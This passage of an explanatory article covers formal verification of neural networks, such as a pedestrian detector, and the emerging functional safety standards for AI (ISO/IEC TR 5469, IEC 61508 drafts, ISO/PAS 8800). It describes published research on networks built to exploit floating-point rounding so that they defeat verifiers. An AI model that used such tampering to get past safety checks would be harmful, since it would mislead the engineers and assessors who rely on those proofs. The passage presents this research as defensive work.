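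The three-neuron network from the discussion of code coverage shows how such a proof works. It reports a pedestrian if its output, 1 − h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃, is at least 0.5. Suppose the clothing has a brightness of 8 and ε is 0.5, so *x₀* lies between 7.5 and 8.5. Then h₁ lies between 3.5 and 4.5, h₂ between 2.5 and 3.5, and h₃ between 1.5 and 2.5. Combining the extremes of these ranges only shows that the output lies between −1 and 3, which doesn't prove that it stays at or above 0.5.

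The range is too wide because the calculation lets h₁ be at its highest while h₂ is at its lowest, although both rise with brightness. Better tools keep each value as a formula in *x₀*:

1 − (x₀ − 4) + 2(x₀ − 5) − (x₀ − 6) = 1

The brightness cancels out, so the output is always 1 and the proof succeeds. If a neuron switches on within the range, the tool can split the range at that point and check each part separately, a method called branch and bound. If the tool checked all brightness values from 0 to 10, it would find that the network misses the pedestrian at 5, an error that tests with 100% code coverage had not revealed.

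### How large a network can tools verify?

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 groups of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 groups. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

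That success rate depends on the choice of problems. The closest network to a pedestrian detector is a version of YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller core than the original. SMIRK's camera produces about 130 times as many pixels. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million weights, but with only 18 problems, and in some of them only one pixel may change. The difficulty of a problem therefore depends on how much of the image may change as well as on the number of weights.

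Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report these results for networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly, and an ε of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two of its 255 steps.

| Images | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
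| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Jordan's small network, trained without this goal, reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nearly 5% of the 60,000 proof attempts for these and three related networks timed out after 1,000 seconds. Le and Cao found that certified shares can also differ widely between random seeds.

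The permitted changes are small compared with those on a road. One group of problems concerns camera movement, which is more realistic than changing each pixel independently, but a typical movement is a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 70 kilometres per hour travels that far in about half a millionth of a second.

### Rounding errors in the verifier

Most verification tools analyze the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but the car's chip rounds its calculations, so its output can differ from the one covered by the proof.

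Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find images that broke a verifier's robustness guarantees. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this does not solve the problem, because the proof still concerns the network as computed in exact arithmetic. They built networks that detect the order and precision of a chip's additions and behave differently as a result, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

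An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce such a network, so these attacks matter most when a manufacturer does not trust its supplier. Networks that nobody has tampered with can still have borderline cases. The 2026 competition reruns each claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the closest cases could turn out differently in another. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by requiring proofs with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. If the network is converted to 8-bit integers, the manufacturer also has to verify the converted version, because the conversion can change individual answers.

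Verifiers can have ordinary bugs as well. In 2026 the winning tool gave one incorrect or unsupported result, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

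### A proof needs a definition of "pedestrian"

A robustness certificate compares the network's answers with one another and not with the truth. If the detector overlooks a person in one image, a valid certificate proves that it will overlook them in every nearby image too. To prove that the detector finds people, a tool would need a property such as

Pedestrian(x) ⇒ p(x) ≥ 0.5, for every image x

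where p(x) is the network's confidence. Existing tools can handle the right side for small networks. For the left side, somebody would have to write a formula that decides from the pixel values whether an image contains a pedestrian. With such a formula, developers would hardly need the network.

Proof is more useful when the inputs have a direct physical meaning. The competition includes networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, and its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state requirements for whole ranges of flight conditions. A radar-based supervisor for a car could have similar requirements, but they would refer to objects and distances, not people.

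Another option is to have a second network generate the images. One group of problems in the competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The developers of these problems attached an image generator to the steering network, so the inputs became the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof can then cover every image the generator produces for a range of positions. For a car, a similar proof would cover only the pedestrians its generator can produce, and the car's developers would have to show that these include wheelchair users, people lying on the road and children in costume.

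## How do newer standards admit learned software?

Newer standards allow a neural network in a safety function if the developers can justify, for that project, why the remaining risk is acceptable. This is looser than the older lists of methods, many of which do not work on a network's weights. Carmakers have had a published document of this kind since December 2024. The new edition of IEC 61508, which covers most other industries, had its final vote in November 2026 and relies on a separate specification that was still a draft in summer 2026.

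### Three technology classes

The newer documents build on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. A technical report gives information and imposes no requirements. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The report offers an example of a classification with three technology classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review the AI with existing functional safety standards.
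- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk as much as necessary.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows additional methods that would be.

These classes depend on the available evidence, so even learned software can be in Class I. If a program learns from data how quickly brakes heat up, and engineers find that it has learned a linear formula, they can check the formula against physics and then treat it like any other engineering knowledge. In theory, a complete explanation of a pedestrian detector would move it into Class I too, but its weights are far too complex for engineers to produce one.

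One product can contain elements from several classes. The pedestrian detector's multiplication and addition libraries can be in Class I, and the Annex A assessment of IEC 61508's methods applies to such elements. According to the report, a deep learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

The boundary between Class II and Class III matters most, because Class III software has no accepted route into a safety function. The boundary also depends on how much risk the function has to remove. If testing were the only additional method available, the 3/p rule would require about 30 independent demands without a failure for a SIL 1 function that acts on demand, but 30 million hours without a failure for a SIL 3 function that works continuously. The same weights could then be in Class II for the first function and Class III for the second.

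A team therefore cannot look up its network's class in advance. It has to find methods that might be sufficient and persuade an assessor that they are, which is the hard part of the work anyway.

### Usage levels from A1 to D

The second half of the classification describes what the AI does. The examples in this table are illustrations for a car.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
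| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make its decisions automatically | A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, unable to make its decisions | A diagnostic program that looks for signs of a failing camera |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make decisions automatically | An assistant that writes the braking code |
| B2 | A development tool without that possibility | A program that sorts test images by weather |
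| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids crowded streets, so the car needs emergency braking less often |
| D | Separate from the safety function, with no effect on it | Music recommendations |

At level D, developers may use AI of any class. At the other five levels, A1 to C, Class I software follows the existing standards, Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", and Class III has no known set of adequate methods. The Class II wording is the same at all five levels, so a team cannot determine from the classification alone how much more evidence a pedestrian detector needs than a route planner.

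SMIRK's pedestrian detector is at level A1, and its model is in Class II at best. The autoencoder that checks for unfamiliar images resembles a diagnostic program, which would put it at A2, but it can cancel braking by itself, so A1 seems the better choice. According to the technical report, the level of a diagnostic function can change with its importance to safety.

Developers can sometimes lower the usage level by redesigning the system. If testers have no reliable source of correct answers, the report suggests separating the risk from the AI's influence, which changes the use to level C. A conventional supervisor that prevents ghost braking independently of the network might allow level C for that hazard. The network would stay at A1 for missed pedestrians, because no other part of the system recognises people.

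A human supervisor is another option but can introduce new risks. In the report's example, an automated car slows down for black ice, and the driver, who hasn't noticed the ice, takes over because the car seems to be driving too cautiously.

### Acceptance criteria for three stages

For software that cannot follow the existing standards directly, ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: data acquisition, knowledge induction, and the processing that produces outputs. Knowledge induction includes training, and processing includes inference. For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, find methods for achieving or checking them, and set acceptance criteria. For the pedestrian detector, they might choose the following:

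| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The images include the people the car will meet | Count wheelchair users by type of chair, viewing angle and light | At least 200 different people, with every pair of attributes represented |
| Knowledge induction | Training gives similar results each time | Train ten networks with different seeds | All ten miss between 5% and 7% of wheelchair users |
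| Processing | The car gets correct answers in time | Test the converted network on the car's chip | At most 7% missed, and every answer within 50 milliseconds |

These numbers are invented, and real ones would need a justification. The criteria also have to be part of an overall argument that meets a general rule for accepting risk. One such rule requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Because an overall comparison can hide a worse result for one group, the team would also need criteria for each important group.

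Run-to-run variance fits best in the middle row of the table. The report's guidance on verification states that both systematic and random errors can occur during training and violate a safety goal. It recommends measures against them during both training and testing. One of its suggestions is cross-validation, which means training several models on different parts of the data and testing each on the part left out of its training. The results vary because of both the data and chance, so they do not measure run-to-run variance alone.

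The report also lists randomised training among the techniques that can make a network more robust, so a team that removed all randomness to make training repeatable could lose some of that robustness. Fixing the random seed instead would make training repeatable without that loss.

### The classes in the third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. For the third edition, the 2025 draft of Part 1, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment, includes the technology classes in its scope. It applies to Class I software and, together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. The draft of Part 3, which covers software in detail, has different wording:

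| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of Part 1 | Applies | Applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Mentioned only for the hardware that runs it |
| Draft of Part 3 | Applies | Named without a condition | Named without a condition |

Read literally, the scope in BSI's draft of Part 3 would include Class III software, for which ISO/IEC TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods. This is more likely an editing error than a decision, because some words in the scope sentence run together and the part about Classes II and III has no verb. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes.

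The note about hardware in Part 1 could mislead buyers because it allows safety integrity levels (SILs) for hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore sell SIL 3 hardware for running neural networks, even if no network that runs on it qualifies for a safety function.

The final draft of the Part 1 text that BSI had circulated lists the changes since 2010 and describes the new wording on AI as a clarification of the scope. The same list item mentions human factors and security, and gives the numbers of the clauses that contain requirements for them. For AI, it gives no clause numbers and points to external guidance instead. The new edition therefore seems to admit neural networks mainly by referring developers to other documents.

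The list of changes in the final draft of Part 3 does not mention AI, but besides the rules on development tools, it includes new requirements for regression testing, which matter to a team that retrains a network. It also includes a separate annex on "data driven systems", which is probably not about machine learning despite its name. According to the contents list published by the Slovenian Institute for Standardization, the corresponding annex in the 2025 draft concerns systems that engineers configure with application data. An example would be a railway signalling program that uses a table of the tracks at each station.

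Part 3 of the edition that BSI released for comment entered formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The final wording on the three classes could still differ from the 2025 drafts, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on either version of the scope.

Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a software company's overview of the new edition, mentions "some provision for non-deterministic algorithms" but gives little detail. Its author, Anton Alexeev, thinks the subject will be ready when an AI app can reliably distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He also considers it an open question how much statistical testing is enough. That question applies to deterministic software too, since a pedestrian detector with frozen weights can be fully deterministic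 and still need statistical testing.

### The specification for Class II

If the final text of IEC 61508 keeps the condition for Class II, ISO/IEC TS 22440 will determine much of what the developers of a pedestrian detector have to do outside the car industry. It turns the subject matter of the technical report into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's project description, lists three situations that Part 1 of the specification covers:

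- AI inside a safety-related function
- A conventional safety function that protects people from a system controlled by AI
- AI that helps engineers design, develop or verify safety-related functions

The specification applies to all kinds of AI unless it states otherwise, and according to BSI's project description, it will include specific details on machine learning. Developers must use it together with an existing functional safety standard, so it supplements IEC 61508.

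Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, says in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that this work aims to bring functional safety management to AI developers. That includes control of requirements and versions, and solid proof that the concept is valid. He is wary of people who feed data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well.

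Kindermann also explains why the industry wants rules. Anyone who uses AI in a safety function today would have to justify that risk after an accident, but one day a manufacturer might have to justify not using AI that could have prevented the accident. Some people in the field believe that day will never come, while others believe it has already come for applications simpler than self-driving cars.

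The specification was still unfinished in mid-2026. MassRobotics' *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, an announcement for an online seminar on 30 June, said that the specification's content might change. The third part will contain examples of application, as an annex of the Bureau of Indian Standards document does. The comment period for the third part's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

If IEC 61508 is published before the specification and keeps the condition in its draft, Class II software will need requirements from a document that is not yet final. Manufacturers would then have to agree with their assessors on a temporary basis for assessment, such as the technical report or a draft of the specification.

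### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry took a different route because it already had a standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but are still dangerous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that this standard, on the "safety of the intended functionality", applies when safety depends on a vehicle correctly perceiving its surroundings through sensors and software. Emergency braking is one of the main applications.

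Under ISO 21448, engineers can analyze a failure to detect a pedestrian in an unusual coat without deciding whether it is a malfunction. They look for a weakness in the function, such as poor recognition of reflective clothing, and for a triggering condition that turns it into a hazard, such as a person in a reflective jacket crossing the road at night. They classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They aim to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

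This suits a neural network better than a search for faulty lines of code. However, each training run can produce different weaknesses, so after retraining, engineers can reuse the known scenarios as tests but must also search for new ones.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in cars

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover weaknesses in their performance. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. The existing standards still govern the hazard analysis.

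The specification does not name the three classes, but ISO explains how they correspond to it. AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient matches Class I. The guidance covers AI that carries out a function or serves as a safety mechanism, which matches usage levels A1, A2 and C.

Its AI safety life cycle covers safety requirements, the choice of technology and architecture, data, testing, safety analysis and operation. Data has a life cycle of its own with seven steps. For wheelchair users, the work could look like this:

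| Step | Possible work |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Work out how missing or wrongly labelled images could make the car miss a wheelchair user |
| Requirements | State which chairs, viewing angles and light conditions the images must include |
| Design | Decide where to record and how to label people in wheelchairs |
| Implementation | Record and label the images |
| Verification | Check the labels and count the images against the requirements |
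| Validation | Check whether the collection resembles what cars meet on real roads |
| Maintenance | Add new types of chair as they appear |

These steps give a team something to review before training starts and let an assessor trace a hazard to specific images. They would also have exposed, most likely at validation, the weakness of a collection with three wheelchairs in one car park.

After release, developers collect data from the field, evaluate new risks and periodically re-examine the safety case. If they retrain the network, they have to validate it again and obtain a new approval before they put it into cars. An annex also addresses the old difficulty of identifying the software units in a system based on neural networks, which matters because ISO 26262 requires unit tests.

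The table of contents clearly emphasizes data, which has its own clause, while no heading mentions random seeds or differences between training runs. Such differences would fit under the principles for training and evaluating models, at the end of the clause on development tools. A team could also include them in the safety analysis by treating an unlucky training run as a possible cause of a weak detector.

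### Targets that each project must derive

The specification leaves the most difficult decision, how to reach an acceptably low risk, to the manufacturer. ISO explains that detailed requirements for this are impossible because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The specification therefore focuses on how to build a safety case for an individual project, with quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

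A hardware supplier can look up the limit of 10 FIT at ASIL D, but the developers of a pedestrian detector have to derive an error rate from their own assumptions. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 10,000 hours, and the driver fails to brake in one case in ten. If the manufacturer accepts one severe accident in 100 million hours, the system may miss

10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 10⁻³

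of these pedestrians, or one in 1,000. Another manufacturer might assume that drivers come to rely on the system and fail to brake half the time. Its limit would be one in 5,000. By the 3/p rule, the first manufacturer would need 3,000 successful encounters and the second 15,000. The more cautious assumption about drivers makes the evidence five times as expensive, so manufacturers have a reason to prefer the other one.

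This flexibility is defensible, because a fixed error rate would be too strict for some functions and too lax for others. But it makes safety cases hard to compare, and the assessor has to judge the assumptions as well as the test results. BMW's method of calculating injury rates from individual situations is one way to make those assumptions explicit.

Large language models are a harder case. The specification is open to every AI method, but supervised machine learning, which uses labelled examples, is the only kind of learning with its own heading in the main text. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token in large amounts of text. A carmaker that buys such a model to interpret traffic scenes usually has no control over that text and may not know what it contains, so it could not carry out most of the seven data steps. The carmaker would have to base its safety case on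 tests and on limits to what the model can do in the car.

More specific rules may follow. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first projects for a series of standards under the number 8800. Part 1 will define the vocabulary. Part 2 will set general requirements that do not depend on the technology, which ISO describes as the foundation for later parts on specific methods such as machine learning. With separate parts, ISO could add rules for a new kind of AI without rewriting the general ones.

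### Railways, machinery and medical devices

Railways are making the smallest change. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) is a draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. It adds guidance on AI and machine learning but leaves the standard's core requirements and recommendations unchanged. A network that detects obstacles on the track would therefore still have to meet requirements written for conventional programs, with advice on interpreting them. The draft went out for comment in April 2026, with publication planned for April 2027.

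Makers of mobile machinery, such as excavators, can find few complex sensors and computing platforms that comply with IEC 61508, according to Gofore. The third edition begins to address how they can use equipment developed under ISO 26262. Reusing a laser scanner is easier than reusing a network that interprets its measurements, because the training data for a detector trained on city streets may not include a worker crouching beside an excavator.

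A change to a machine can also make a network's answers wrong while the network's input stays the same. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the safe distance increases, but the distance sensor gives the same readings as before. The model therefore accepts distances that have become dangerous. The engineers have to redefine the safe distance first, because more images or another training run with the old labels would not help.

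Of these arrangements, the FDA's change control plans for medical devices come closest to dealing with variation between training runs, because their acceptance criteria apply to whichever network the next run produces. A manufacturer could include in such a plan a comparison of networks trained with several random seeds.
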